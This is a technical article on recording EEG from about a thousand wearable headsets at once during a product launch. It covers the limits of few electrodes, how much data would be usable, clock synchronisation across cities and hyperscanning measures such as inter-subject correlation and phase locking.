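Eight electrodes cannot show where in the brain a signal began, because they measure only eight voltages at a time and a model of the cortex may contain thousands of possible sources. Researchers narrow the choice by assuming, for example, that the active area is small or that neighbouring areas behave alike. With eight channels, the result depends mostly on those assumptions. A full cap has the same problem to a lesser degree, and its closely spaced electrodes at least show the shape of the voltage pattern across the head.

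Having few channels also makes artifacts harder to remove. A blink might add 100 µV at the forehead and 10 µV at the back of the head. If blinks were the only artifact, software could subtract a tenth of the forehead signal from the signal at the back. This would remove the blink, but it would also subtract a little of the brain activity recorded at the forehead. If the person also clenches their jaw, the muscles add a different pattern to both electrodes, and two voltages are not enough to separate the blink, the muscle activity and the brain activity.

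Independent component analysis (ICA) extends this idea to a whole cap. It treats each channel as a weighted sum of hidden signals, or components, and looks for weights that make the components statistically independent. A researcher or a program then picks out the components that look like blinks, muscle or heartbeat, sets them to zero and adds the rest back together. Standard ICA finds at most as many components as there are channels. On an eight-channel recording, blinks, sideways eye movements, two jaw muscles, the neck and one poor contact could use up six components. That would leave two for brain activity, and some brain activity would end up in the components set to zero.

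The Guangxi standard recommends 32 electrodes for simple interfaces based on imagined movement, and 64 or 128 for complex research on thinking or for clinical monitoring. Eight can be enough for a narrow task. For example, a few electrodes over the visual area at the back of the head can detect which of several flickering lights a person is looking at, because the brain's response repeats at the frequency of the light. Meng and colleagues tested SignBrain this way with lights from 8 to 26.9 Hz. At each of the six frequencies they examined, the strongest response at a single electrode was within 0.06 Hz of the flicker.

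Extra sensors can compensate for some of the missing channels. The NSW364 has a motion sensor that records when the head moves. The ND1000 records muscle and heartbeat signals, which software can use to find disturbances from the muscles and heart in the brain channels.

### Wearable and laboratory equipment on the same head

The best way to test a wearable is to record the same people with it and with a laboratory system. Meng and colleagues did this with SignBrain and the BrainAmp DC, a 32-channel desktop amplifier. They made both recordings on the same day while people rested with their eyes closed, filtered them to 0.5–40 Hz and compared the strength of each frequency. The background noise looked similar in both. SignBrain did better than a 14-channel consumer headset from the American company Emotiv in the same kind of comparison.

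This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The participants sat still with their eyes closed, so they hardly blinked. The filter stopped at 40 Hz, which removed the mains hum from both recordings before the comparison. Meng and colleagues compared the graphs by eye and do not report how many people took part in the test.

They also compared the two systems on a harder task, in which people with closed eyes imagined writing each letter of the alphabet for three seconds. They trained the same software on 800 sets of data from SignBrain and 900 from the BrainAmp. It identified 86.5 per cent of letters with the wearable and 81.1 per cent with the laboratory system. The wearable clearly kept the information that the software needed, but it is less certain what that information was. The letters came in a preset order, so a slow change in the electrode contacts could have helped the software tell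 early letters from late ones. However, such drift should make it confuse neighbouring letters, and none of the errors they list is of that kind. The software could also have picked up tiny movements of the eyes or hands.

Comparing two EEG systems is difficult because two electrodes cannot occupy the same spot. Researchers either place them side by side or record with one system after the other, and a person may grow drowsy between recordings. The systems may also use different references. *Validation of a wireless dry electrode system for electroencephalography* compared a wireless headset with five dry electrodes to a wired system with 21 electrodes and conductive paste. The headset took its reference from one ear and the wired system from both, which alone would make the traces differ. The headset's electrodes sat along the midline and on both sides of the top of the head, so a good match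 would leave the forehead, temples and back of the head untested.

The most important figure for recording a crowd is the share of data that researchers had to discard. SignBrain's developers have collected more than 400 recordings, including 353 at two Beijing hospitals, mostly from outpatients. This is good evidence that staff can fit such a headset quickly in a busy clinic, but the developers do not report how many recordings failed or how many minutes of each were usable.

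### A thousand headsets in use

Under the Guangxi standard, the operator should have a degree in a relevant subject and have passed a written and a practical exam. The standard also sets a minimum number of training hours, but the published text still has the placeholder "[X]" instead of a number. The operator should clean the participant's scalp with alcohol, check every contact and watch the signal throughout the recording. The participant should sit still in a quiet, comfortable room.

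At a product launch, by contrast, people turn to look at the stage, talk to their neighbours and laugh. Turning the head tenses the neck muscles, which lie close to the electrodes at the back, and clapping shakes the headset. Applause also disrupts everyone's recording at the same moment, so the noise doesn't average out across the crowd, and poorly designed software could misclassify it as a shared brain response. Participants at home may have sat more quietly, but they probably had less help.

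Small failure rates add up across electrodes. Suppose each of eight electrodes has a 95 per cent chance of good contact for the whole session, independently of the others. The chance that all eight stay good is 0.95⁸, or 66 per cent, so about 660 of a thousand people would have a complete recording. In practice the number would be somewhat higher, because bad contacts cluster on the same heads, where the hair is thick or the headset doesn't fit. A bad reference electrode, however, ruins all eight channels at once.

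Blinks can also reduce the amount of usable recording. People blink roughly 15 times a minute. If the blinks come at random and researchers cut the recording into two-second pieces, each piece contains half a blink on average, and the chance that it contains none is e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent. A laboratory with a full cap would remove the blinks by ICA and keep nearly all of the recording. With eight channels, researchers may have to discard the 39 per cent of pieces that contain blinks or accept a cruder correction.

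The table combines the two losses for a thousand people who each wear a device for an hour. The rejection rates are assumptions. The lowest is about what a careful laboratory might expect, and the middle one is close to the 95 per cent example.

| Recordings rejected | People left | Hours left | Hours left without the pieces that contain blinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 900 | about 550 |
| 30% | 700 | 700 | about 425 |
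| 50% | 500 | 500 | about 300 |

Even the amount in the last row would be a large EEG dataset for the field. But of the thousand hours that NeuroDance's team expected from a session, only 300 to 550 could be clean, and that estimate still includes periods of applause. Anyone training a model on the data would need to know which hours are clean.

To let outsiders judge the recording, the company would need to publish these figures:

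- the input noise of each device, with its unit and frequency range
- the common-mode rejection, measured with unequal contacts as well as on a test bench, and the input impedance at 50 Hz
- the number, positions and type of electrodes, and the position of the reference
- the contact impedances at the start and end of the session, as a distribution over all participants
- the share of samples lost on the radio link
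- the share of channels and minutes that passed a quality check, with the rule for passing, separately for the hall and for other places
- a comparison with a laboratory amplifier on the same people, some of them moving

The presenter could have caught many bad recordings on the day by asking everyone to close their eyes for a minute and then open them for a minute. In most people, the alpha rhythm at the back of the head grows stronger within seconds of closing the eyes. Some healthy people have little alpha rhythm, so a missing change doesn't prove that a headset failed. But if half the crowd showed no change, the most likely cause would be the electrodes.

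## Putting a thousand recordings on one clock

To compare two people's brain signals, researchers need to know when each device measured each voltage. 快科技 attributed the millisecond alignment to a dedicated timing and calibration algorithm (授时校准算法). It did not explain how the algorithm works, and little can be inferred from its name, because 授时 is the ordinary Chinese term for distributing standard time by satellite, radio or network. The reports described the alignment only as 毫秒级, "on the scale of milliseconds", which could mean an error of one millisecond or several.

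### Arrival times and timestamps

The simplest method would be to timestamp each packet of data when it reaches a central server, but this would misdate the samples because they are delayed by different amounts on the way. The headset collects a batch of samples, waits for the radio channel to be free and sends the batch to a phone or router, which passes it to the internet. Kothe, Shirazi and colleagues (2025), in *The lab streaming layer for synchronized multimodal recording*, tested a muscle recorder that sent its samples in batches of about 20 milliseconds. The first sample in each batch had waited nearly 20 milliseconds before it was sent and the last hardly at all, but they arrived together.

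The time data take to reach a server also varies. Suppose the delay to a server in Beijing is 15 milliseconds from the launch hall and 45 from a flat in Guangdong. If one person in each place blinks at the same instant, the server registers the blinks 30 milliseconds apart. If someone else in the flat then starts a video and the delay from there rises to 120 milliseconds, the next pair of simultaneous blinks will appear 105 milliseconds apart.

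It is better to attach a timestamp to each sample before it crosses the network. Lab Streaming Layer (LSL), free software by Kothe and colleagues that is common in EEG laboratories, does this on the computer connected to the recording device. A slow network then delays the data but doesn't change the timestamps. However, a thousand devices now have up to a thousand clocks, which show different times and run at different speeds. Four sources of error need separate treatment.

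| Source of error | What happens | Possible size | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock offset | two clocks show different times at the same moment | milliseconds to minutes | measure it and subtract it |
| Clock drift | the offset changes because the clocks run at different speeds | tens of milliseconds an hour | measure the offset repeatedly |
| Variable network delay | messages between the clocks take different times to arrive, which disturbs the measurement of the offset | milliseconds to hundreds of milliseconds | keep only the fastest exchanges |
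| Device delay | a sample waits before it gets its timestamp | often tens of milliseconds | feed in a pulse whose time is known |

### Measuring the offset between two clocks

Computers on the internet commonly set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). *Network Time Protocol Version 4* (Mills, Martin and colleagues, 2010) specifies the current version. The protocol compares two clocks by sending a message in each direction.

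A headset, or the phone connected to it, sends a short message to a server and notes the time on its own clock, t0. The server notes when the message arrives, t1, and when the reply leaves, t2, both on the server's clock. The headset then notes when the reply arrives, t3, on its own clock again. Let θ be the amount by which the server's clock is ahead, a the time the outward message takes, and b the time the reply takes. Then

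t1 = t0 + a + θ

t3 = t2 + b − θ.

Rearranging gives t1 − t0 = θ + a and t2 − t3 = θ − b. Adding these and halving the result gives

((t1 − t0) + (t2 − t3)) / 2 = θ + (a − b)/2.

If both journeys take equally long, the last term is zero and the left side is exactly the clock offset. Subtracting one equation from the other removes θ and leaves the total travel time, without the time the server spent preparing its reply:

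(t3 − t0) − (t2 − t1) = a + b.

In the example below, the server's clock is 200 milliseconds ahead and the server takes 5 milliseconds to reply. The columns differ only in how the 40 milliseconds of travel time divide between the two directions.

| Milliseconds | 20 out, 20 back | 30 out, 10 back |
|---|---|---|
| t0, headset's clock | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| t1, server's clock | 1,220 | 1,230 |
| t2, server's clock | 1,225 | 1,235 |
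| t3, headset's clock | 1,045 | 1,045 |
| Calculated offset | 200 | 210 |
| Calculated travel time | 40 | 40 |

When travel times in the two directions differ, the calculated offset is wrong by half the difference, here 10 milliseconds. The calculated travel time is the same in both columns, so it can't be used to detect the error. Repeating the exchange over the same route produces the same error. IETF's *Network Time Protocol Version 5* (2025), the draft of the protocol's next version, still calculates the offset from timestamps at both ends, so it would not remove the problem.

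The travel time does limit the error. Beijing and Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong, are about 1,900 kilometres apart, and light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a message takes at least about 9.5 milliseconds each way. If the round trip takes 40 milliseconds, the most uneven split is 30.5 and 9.5, and the error is at most 10.5 milliseconds. To guarantee an error below one millisecond from timing messages alone, the round trip would have to take less than 21 milliseconds, which leaves only about 2 milliseconds for detours and switching equipment. The actual error is usually much smaller because much of the delay is the same in both directions, but confirming this for a particular route requires an independent measurement.

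Random delays are easier to deal with. Congestion can only slow a message, so the fastest exchange is the one it affected least. LSL makes about ten exchanges within 200 milliseconds and keeps the offset from the fastest, a method called a "clock filter" that comes from NTP. On a local network, Kothe and colleagues assume that the remaining error is well under a millisecond. Over a long route, the filter removes the effect of temporary congestion, but not the error that arises when replies always take a shorter path than requests.

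A fixed error of this kind would be easy to miss at a launch. If all the headsets in Guangdong reached a Beijing server by the same uneven route, they would all be wrong by the same amount. They would match closely when compared with one another, but the whole group would be 10 milliseconds out of sync with the hall in Beijing.

### Correcting for drift

Most electronic clocks count the vibrations of a small quartz crystal, and no two crystals vibrate at quite the same rate. If the clocks in two headsets differ by 20 parts per million, they drift apart by 20 microseconds every second, which adds up to a millisecond after 50 seconds and 72 milliseconds after an hour. Synchronising the headsets once at the start is therefore not enough for an hour-long recording.

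Sample timing drifts with the clock. A headset set to take 250 samples a second should take 900,000 in an hour. If its clock runs 20 parts per million fast, it will take 18 extra samples. At 4 milliseconds each, these add up to the same 72 milliseconds.

The remedy is to keep measuring the offset. By default, LSL repeats its series of exchanges every 5 seconds, or 720 times in an hour. Plotted against time, the measured offsets scatter around a nearly straight line whose slope is the drift. The analysis software described in *MoBILAB* fits a straight line to these noisy offsets and uses it to correct the timestamps. Fitting a line also averages out random error. If each of the 720 estimates is off by a random 2 milliseconds or so, the fitted line will typically be off by less than 0.1 milliseconds in the middle of the session and about 0.15 at the ends. But an error from unequal paths shifts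 every estimate in the same direction, so fitting a line doesn't remove it.

Crystals also change speed with temperature. As a headset warms up on somebody's head, its clock may drift at a changing rate, and a single straight line fitted to that drift will be slightly wrong for much of the session. Researchers can fit shorter stretches separately, but each fit then has fewer measurements.

Even when their timestamps are correct, the headsets sample at different times. One might sample at 0, 4 and 8 milliseconds and another at 1.3, 5.3 and 9.3. Resampling calculates the voltage each headset would have measured at a common set of times. This works because each headset has already filtered out frequencies too fast for its sampling rate, so the voltage between samples can be calculated from the samples themselves. A device that samples every 4 milliseconds can therefore be used in a recording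 aligned to one millisecond.

The method depends on steady sampling. Kothe and colleagues warn that smoothing the timestamps can badly distort a recording if the device changes its sampling rate or loses many packets, as a Bluetooth device does when it moves in and out of range. They recommend dividing the number of samples received by the length of the recording and comparing the result with the advertised rate. With a thousand wireless headsets, software would have to run that check automatically and set aside the recordings that fail.

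### The delay before the timestamp

Exchanging messages between clocks cannot measure the delay before a sample receives its timestamp. The amplifier's filter adds to this delay, as do batching and the Bluetooth link if the phone adds the timestamp. Kothe and colleagues report that the total is usually a few tens of milliseconds and advise researchers to measure it for every set-up.

They did so by sending the same electrical pulse to a laboratory EEG amplifier and a separate measuring device. With everything running on one computer, the pulse appeared 12.20 milliseconds later in the EEG. When they kept the same amplifier but spread the work over several networked computers, the delay fell to 6.26 milliseconds. In both set-ups, the delay varied by only about 0.15 milliseconds from pulse to pulse. (The article gives these figures as 156 and 145 milliseconds, evidently a misprint for microseconds.)

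*Everyday Activity Science and Engineering Table Setting Dataset* describes a more extreme case, in which researchers used many kinds of sensor to record people laying a table. In the synchronisation logs, timestamps varied by only 0.98 milliseconds on average. But when someone clapped hard in view of all the sensors, the researchers could confirm only that the video streams agreed to within 0.4 seconds, because cameras can hold images for a while before passing them on.

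If all the headsets have the same delay, it cancels out when researchers compare people. Unequal delays do not, and the July system would have been more exposed to them if, as 中金在线 reported, it aligned signals from different devices. The ND1000 and the ND8 may well have different delays, and connecting the same headset to two phone models could add another difference. A careful organiser would measure the delay for each combination of headset and phone before the event and subtract it.

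### Ways of sharing time

One solution is to record everyone through the same EEG system, so there is only one clock. *A two for one special* describes doing this for two people with a system built for one, because separate amplifiers are expensive and hard to synchronise. This works when the people sit close together, but not when they are in different cities.

Another method is to send all the devices the same trigger. *A wearable group-synchronized EEG system for multi-subject brain–computer interfaces* (Huang, Huan and colleagues, 2023) describes ten 56-gram wireless amplifiers that work this way. When a sensor detects a flash on a screen, a transmitter broadcasts a radio signal on its own channel, and each amplifier marks its data when the signal arrives. The marks had a fixed delay of about 4 milliseconds, which researchers can subtract, and a varying delay of about 0.9 milliseconds,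 which they can't. The smaller figure in the article's summary, a "minimum synchronization error" of 237 microseconds, was the best result in repeated tests. Users can be up to 10 metres apart.

Satellites can provide a trigger over any distance. Navigation satellites, including those in China's BeiDou system, carry atomic clocks, and a receiver on the ground can get the time from them to well under a microsecond. The receiver needs a clear view of the sky, which a headset in a conference hall may not have. But a receiver on the roof can keep a local server on time, and the headsets can compare their clocks with that server over the building's network.

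The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) exchanges messages much as NTP does, but the network equipment timestamps them, and switches can record how long they held each one. This removes most of the timing uncertainty caused by software and queues. According to Kothe and colleagues, PTP requires dedicated hardware. A company could install that hardware in a hall but could hardly expect participants to have it at home.

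| Method | Accuracy | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| NTP | a few hundred microseconds on a fast local network; a few tens of milliseconds if devices check the time only every 36 hours (Mills and colleagues) | anywhere with a network, but unequal paths matter more over distance |
| PTP | designed for under a microsecond | networks with suitable hardware |
| Satellite time | a few tens of microseconds for a typical server with such a reference clock (Mills and colleagues) | anywhere with an antenna outdoors |
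| Shared radio trigger | about 0.9 ms of varying delay (Huang and colleagues) | one room |
| LSL | about 0.5 ms between an EEG and a muscle recorder (Kothe and colleagues) | one local network |

These figures measure different things. The NTP and satellite figures describe computer clocks, while the last two come from signals fed through real recorders, so they include some of the devices' own irregularities. An EEG system that used satellite time would still have to deal with the delay inside the headset.

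LSL, developed at the Swartz Center for Computational Neuroscience, has performed well over a local network. In the centre's 2013 test, *LSL Validation*, moving part of the set-up to a second computer changed the measured timing by only 0.29 milliseconds. But LSL's developers explicitly left transport across the internet out of their aims. According to the centre's *Timing Synchronization in EEG Experiments*, 50-millisecond accuracy takes minimal effort, but one-millisecond accuracy takes work.

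For July's event, the obvious design would have been a satellite-controlled time server in each city and a local synchronisation method in each hall. Everything this needs is on the market, so millisecond alignment between two prepared venues is plausible. People who joined from home would have been harder to include, because the organisers did not control their routers, phones or network route to the server.

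### What a timing error costs

A timing error matters more for a fast brain rhythm than for a slow one. The position of a wave within its cycle is its phase, measured in degrees, with 360° for a full cycle. A timing error shifts the phase by

phase error = 360° × frequency × time error.

| Rhythm | 1 ms | 10 ms | 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz (delta) | 0.7° | 7° | 36° |
| 10 Hz (alpha) | 3.6° | 36° | 180° |
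| 20 Hz (beta) | 7° | 72° | 360° |
| 40 Hz (gamma) | 14° | 144° | 720° |

In the 50-millisecond column, the error at 20 Hz is exactly one cycle, so two steady waves would appear to match perfectly even though each peak would be lined up with the wrong one.

A press report could describe errors of 1 millisecond and 9 milliseconds both as 毫秒级 ("millisecond-level"), but a 9-millisecond error shifts the phase of a 10 Hz alpha rhythm by 32°.

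Whether a timing error stays constant often matters more than its size. Some measures of similarity between brains depend on whether the phase difference between two people stays the same from moment to moment. A constant error of 10 milliseconds shifts this difference by a fixed amount. But an uncorrected drift of 72 milliseconds an hour would rotate the difference at 10 Hz by 259° during the session and make two steadily linked rhythms look unrelated.

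Timing errors that differ from person to person weaken the response in a group average. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average keeps a fraction e^(−2π²f²σ²) of a response at frequency f. At 10 Hz, that fraction is 99.8 per cent when σ is 1 millisecond, 82 per cent when it is 10 milliseconds and 45 per cent when it is 20. Adding more people reduces the noise in the average but does not restore the lost part of the response.

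Huang and colleagues fed the same 10 Hz wave to their ten amplifiers for two hours and found an average correlation of 99.8 per cent between the recordings. The correlation between two otherwise identical waves is the cosine of their phase difference. At 10 Hz, a timing error of one millisecond shifts the phase by 3.6°, which would lower the correlation to 99.8 per cent even without any noise. Since the amplifiers did add some noise, the real error was probably smaller. An error of 10 milliseconds would have lowered the correlation to 81 per cent.

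Many uses of EEG don't need this accuracy. An error of 50 milliseconds is tolerable when measuring whether an audience's alpha rhythm became stronger during a ten-second film clip. A model that learns from each person's recording separately doesn't need the recordings to be aligned with each other, although it may need accurate labels for what each person was seeing or doing.

### The same moment and the same experience

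Even perfect clocks can't ensure that people in different places see and hear the same thing at the same time. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so if a presenter in Beijing claps, a listener 30 metres from the stage hears it 87 milliseconds later, unless a nearby loudspeaker delivers it sooner. Live video commonly reaches viewers several seconds late, and by different amounts, because each player stores some video in advance to avoid interruptions. One viewer in Guangdong might see the clap 4 seconds after it happened, and a neighbour 6 seconds after.

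If researchers line up these recordings by the clock, they will compare one person's response to the clap with another's response to whatever came before it. To compare responses to the same event, they have to line the recordings up by that event, which requires a marker in each recording showing when the sound or image reached that participant.

A loudspeaker or screen responds some time after the presenting software sends its command, so the command alone doesn't mark the start of a sound or image accurately enough. Pérez, Monahan and Lambon Ralph (2021), in *Joint recording of EEG and audio signals in hyperscanning and pseudo-hyperscanning experiments*, recorded the sound alongside the EEG so they could correct for the delay between the software's signal and the start of the sound. (Hyperscanning means recording the brain activity of two or more people at the same time.) For video, a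 small light sensor can mark the timing by detecting a flashing square in the corner of the screen, much as Huang and colleagues' trigger does.

In a hall, one microphone and one light sensor would be enough, with a correction for each row's distance from the loudspeakers. At home, each participant needs their own marker. The phone that receives the EEG could record the soundtrack through its microphone, and software could match that recording to the original broadcast. This wouldn't work with wireless headphones, because the microphone wouldn't pick up their sound. The headphones also add a delay.

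If every recording has a marker from the same film, differences between the clocks in different cities hardly matter, because researchers can align each person's EEG with that person's own marker, even if the participants watched on different days. Researchers need a common clock when people in different cities respond to one another, as in a conversation or a game, and the order of events is part of the research question. For an audience watching a product launch, good markers would have been more useful than a good clock, but none of the July accounts mentions markers.

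### Moving and storing the data

The amount of data is modest. Suppose a thousand people each wear eight channels that store 250 samples a second, with three bytes per sample. Together they produce

1,000 × 8 × 250 × 3 = 6,000,000 bytes per second,

or 6 megabytes. An hour of this is 21.6 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The rate is 48 million bits per second, and a good home internet connection can carry that.

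Packaging adds to the amount of data sent. In Huang and colleagues' format, a set of eight readings takes 24 bytes, and a header, a counter, a trigger mark and the battery level bring it to 35. At 250 samples a second, a thousand such devices would send 8.75 megabytes per second. If each set were sent separately, the server would also have to handle 250,000 packets a second. Bundling 40 sets together makes a packet of 1,400 bytes, just below the usual limit of 1,500, and cuts the number of packets to 6,250 a second. Bundling also delays the data by up to 160 milliseconds, which does no harm to a recording with timestamps but would hinder someone trying to steer a drone.

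Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the internet's standard method for reliable delivery, resends lost packets, so the data arrive complete but sometimes late. User Datagram Protocol (UDP), a simpler method, doesn't resend them, so the data arrive promptly but with gaps where packets were lost. TCP suits the EEG data, but Mills and colleagues point out that it can do harm when used for the clock messages, because resending a message lengthens its apparent travel time and makes the timing measurement inaccurate.

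If a headset recording 250 samples a second loses ten of them and the software joins the remaining pieces, everything after the gap appears 40 milliseconds too early. A counter in each packet prevents this by showing how many samples are missing.

A buffer, which holds data until it can be sent, can cover a short loss of connection. At the assumed rate, one person produces 6 kilobytes of data per second, so a buffer for a ten-minute interruption needs only 3.6 megabytes. If the headsets stored the whole session, the network would only have to carry clock messages during the event, and live data would be needed only for the audience display.

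A thousand devices using LSL's default settings would make 2,000 clock exchanges a second, or 4,000 small packets. Kothe and colleagues report that these exchanges can overload a busy wireless network and cause gaps in the data. During stress tests with hundreds of streams, some consumer network equipment crashed before their software did. The largest human recording they describe had just over 40 streams. Keeping a thousand headsets connected for an hour would be an engineering achievement, even if each step used familiar methods.

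### How new the timing was

Most research on groups still uses very few people. *Analysis of inter-brain synchrony in group-based electroencephalography to assess task-dependent interactions* used three Bluetooth caps and LSL. Kim, Jun and Nam (2026), in *A reproducible EEG hyperscanning dataset for triadic social decision-making*, also recorded three people at a time, playing a game in which each chose whether to cooperate.

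Equipment for about ten people is available, and buyers already ask for millisecond timing. In an undated call for suppliers, Tsinghua University asked for portable recorders that could synchronise at least ten people to within one millisecond, with wireless synchronisation to the same accuracy. The recorders were for heart activity, skin conductance, movement and other signals rather than EEG, but EEG recorders also need synchronised clocks. The university asked suppliers for examples of similar equipment they had provided and required them to bring the device in for testing. Each recorder needed at least 64 gigabytes of storage, enough for nearly 3,000 hours of the eight-channel EEG assumed above. In a companion call, Tsinghua asked for one-millisecond wireless synchronisation without the ten-person requirement.

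Huang and colleagues had already come close to one-millisecond accuracy in wireless timing with ten EEG devices in 2023. If NeuroDance's claim is right, the advance was to maintain that accuracy with a hundred times as many devices and across about 1,900 kilometres.

Kim and colleagues' article shows why a stated accuracy needs to be measured. Their software would have stopped the recording if it had detected a delay above 2 milliseconds, which never happened. But they explain that 2 milliseconds was a program setting, not a measured error. They didn't check the timing independently with a shared pulse, so they don't know how far apart in time their three headsets were. NeuroDance's "millisecond" could likewise be a measured result, a specification or a software threshold.

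### A test with one pulse

The most direct test would feed simultaneous pulses to devices in every city. A satellite receiver at each site would produce an electrical pulse once a second, and pulses from receivers in Beijing and Guangdong would coincide to within about a microsecond. A simple circuit would reduce them to roughly the size of a brain signal and pass them to the electrode inputs of some of the headsets. The data would then travel through the same phones, wireless networks and software as data from the other headsets. After NeuroDance's system aligned the recordings, each pulse should appear at the same time in all of them. Any difference would be the total error, including device delay and unequal network paths.

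A device that samples every 4 milliseconds can't time a single pulse precisely, because the pulse could have begun at any point between two samples. Clock drift makes it possible to get a more precise time from many pulses. If the device's clock is off by 20 parts per million, its sampling times shift by 20 microseconds a second relative to the pulses, so after 200 seconds the pulses have fallen across the whole 4-millisecond interval. Averaging over those pulses gives the timing to a fraction of a millisecond.

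The test should cover each headset model and each type of phone, both in the crowded hall and in ordinary homes. The organisers should disconnect some headsets on purpose and let them rejoin. The test should last the whole session, since the first minute would reveal little drift. Testing all thousand devices would be unnecessary. If the organisers picked 60 at random and none was ever more than a millisecond out, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one device in 20 exceeded that limit. The results would fit on a single graph, with time along the bottom, timing error up the side and a different colour for each city.

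## What simultaneous recordings can show about groups

NeuroDance promotes group EEG as a way to measure communication, consensus and learning. Researchers have practised hyperscanning, the simultaneous recording of several people's brains, for more than twenty years. The first EEG hyperscanning study, in 2006, recorded groups of four people playing a card game. Researchers often find that people's brain signals become more alike when they pay attention to the same thing. This does not show consensus, because two people can follow an argument equally closely and disagree about it. It is also hard to tell whether people affected one another or merely saw and heard the same things, in which case there was no need to record them together.

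### Inter-subject correlation

Inter-subject correlation measures how closely two people's signals rise and fall together while they follow the same events. If xₜ and yₜ are their voltages at moment t, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the whole recording, then

r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₜ − x̄)² × Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²].

The correlation r between two people's signals is 1 if the signals have exactly the same shape, 0 if they have no consistent relation, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. The size of the signals doesn't affect r, which helps when some electrodes pick up weaker signals than others. For a group of N people, researchers average r over all N(N−1)/2 pairs.

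Suppose Li, Wang and Zhao watch a film, and their headsets record these voltages at five moments, in microvolts:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Wang | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| Zhao | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Each row averages zero and the squares of its values add up to 10, so the bottom of the fraction is 10 for every pair. For Li and Wang, the top is 2 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8, which gives a correlation of 0.8. The correlation is 0.1 for Li and Zhao and −0.1 for Wang and Zhao. The average of the three correlations is 0.27.

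The same numbers also give a score for each person, which is their average correlation with the other two. Li's score is 0.45, Wang's is 0.35 and Zhao's is 0. Zhao may have been looking at a phone, but a loose electrode would produce the same score.

Correlations in real EEG are much lower because most of each recording is unrelated to the film. If the film evokes a shared response with a typical size of 2 µV, and the rest of each recording has a typical size of 10 µV, the expected correlation between two viewers is 2² / (2² + 10²), or about 0.04.

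Dmochowski, Bezdek and colleagues (2014), in *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing*, made the shared part easier to find by combining channels. Their method, correlated component analysis, gives each channel a weight, the same for every viewer, and adds the weighted channels into one signal. It chooses the set of weights w that makes

wᵀR_between w / wᵀR_within w

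as large as possible. R_between holds the covariances (a measure of how two signals vary together) between different people's channels, and R_within holds those among each person's own channels. Because the method searches for similarity, it will find a little even in noise. Researchers therefore repeat the calculation after shifting the recordings in time by random amounts, and count only the similarity that exceeds the shifted result.

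### Phase locking

The phase-locking value measures whether two rhythms keep a steady timing relative to each other, however strong they are. If φₜ and ψₜ are the phases of two people's alpha rhythms at moment t, the value over T moments is

PLV = (1/T) |Σ e^(i(φₜ − ψₜ))|.

Each term in the sum is an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of the phase difference, and the PLV is the length of the average arrow. If the difference is always 40°, all the arrows point the same way and the PLV is 1. If half of them point to 0° and half to 90°, the PLV is 0.71. If they are spread evenly around the circle, they cancel out and the PLV is 0.

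Two strangers in separate buildings can have a high phase-locking value (PLV) if it is calculated over a short segment. Suppose one has an alpha rhythm of 10 Hz and the other 10.2 Hz. Their phase difference changes by only 72° in one second, which gives a PLV of 0.94. Over five seconds, the phase difference changes by a full 360° and the PLV falls to 0. Several hyperscanning studies calculated PLV over segments shorter than 0.8 seconds.

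Burgess (2013), in *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies*, compares these strangers to two pendulum clocks too far apart to affect each other. If the clocks run at the same speed, their pendulums stay in step, or out of step by a constant amount, without any contact. Influence is evident only when the pendulums adjust to each other, as Christiaan Huygens noticed in 1665 with two clocks hanging from the same beam. Their pendulums shifted until they swung in exact opposition, because each clock moved the beam slightly, which nudged the other.

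To see how often EEG researchers might mistake similar brain activity for interaction between people, Burgess took recordings of ten people who had sat alone in separate sessions and analysed them as 45 pairs. With 28 electrodes on each head, every pair had 784 possible links between the two brains. When the people closed their eyes, 170 of the links became significantly stronger in the alpha band. After a picture of a face appeared, 145 became stronger in the theta band. Burgess had corrected for the number of tests, so chance did not explain these results. The recordings had become more alike because nearly everyone's alpha rhythm becomes stronger and more regular when they close their eyes, and regular rhythms have steadier phase differences.

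If a presenter dims the lights or the crowd starts to clap, everyone's EEG changes together, so the phase-locking value (PLV) may rise between audience members who are unaware of each other.

Burgess recommends using circular correlation to test for the adjustment itself, by checking whether one person's rhythm runs slightly ahead of its expected timing when the other's does. In simulations, the true strength of the connection accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in circular correlation but only 16 per cent of the variation in the PLV. The advantage was smaller when one signal followed the other by 100 milliseconds, and circular correlation still produced a few false links among the people recorded alone. In *Arbitrary methodological decisions skew inter-brain synchronization estimates in hyperscanning-EEG studies*, Zimmermann, Schultz-Nielsen and colleagues (2024) propose a more reliable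 way to calculate circular correlation and warn that common choices in preparing the data can change the results of such studies.

### When simultaneous recording is necessary

Researchers can record people watching the same film at different times, then use the film's timeline to align the recordings. They therefore need to record people simultaneously only if the people can influence one another or share an unrepeatable event, such as a live performance.

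In *EEG in the classroom*, Poulsen, Kamronn and colleagues (2017) compared people who watched six-minute film clips alone on a tablet with people who watched in groups of nine on a classroom screen. Inter-subject correlation rose and fell at similar points in the film in both settings, and the pattern resembled earlier laboratory results. The researchers found no significant difference in average similarity between watching alone and watching together, though with seven usable recordings per group they could have missed a small one. They detected the correlation even though their timing was uncertain by up to 16 milliseconds.

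The July launch falls partly into each category, assuming that the participants were following the presentation. People in the hall could hear one another laugh and applaud, and nobody could repeat the occasion exactly. The online audience watched the presentation as a video. NeuroDance could have shown them the same video a week later, one at a time, and calculated the similarity between their EEG recordings in the same way. Applause from the hall could influence the online viewers, but they could influence the people in the hall only if those people could see or hear them.

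The event would have made better use of simultaneous recording if people in Beijing and Guangdong had played a game or negotiated over a video link. The reports don't describe any such interaction, so the July data are better suited to studying what an audience pays attention to than how people communicate.

### Predicting what an audience likes

Dmochowski and colleagues recorded EEG from 16 people as they watched the first episode of the television series *The Walking Dead*, which had already been broadcast. They compared the viewers' inter-subject correlation with the number of tweets about each scene and the size of the television audience in each minute. In another experiment, 12 people watched 20 Super Bowl adverts that a panel of more than 7,000 had rated online.

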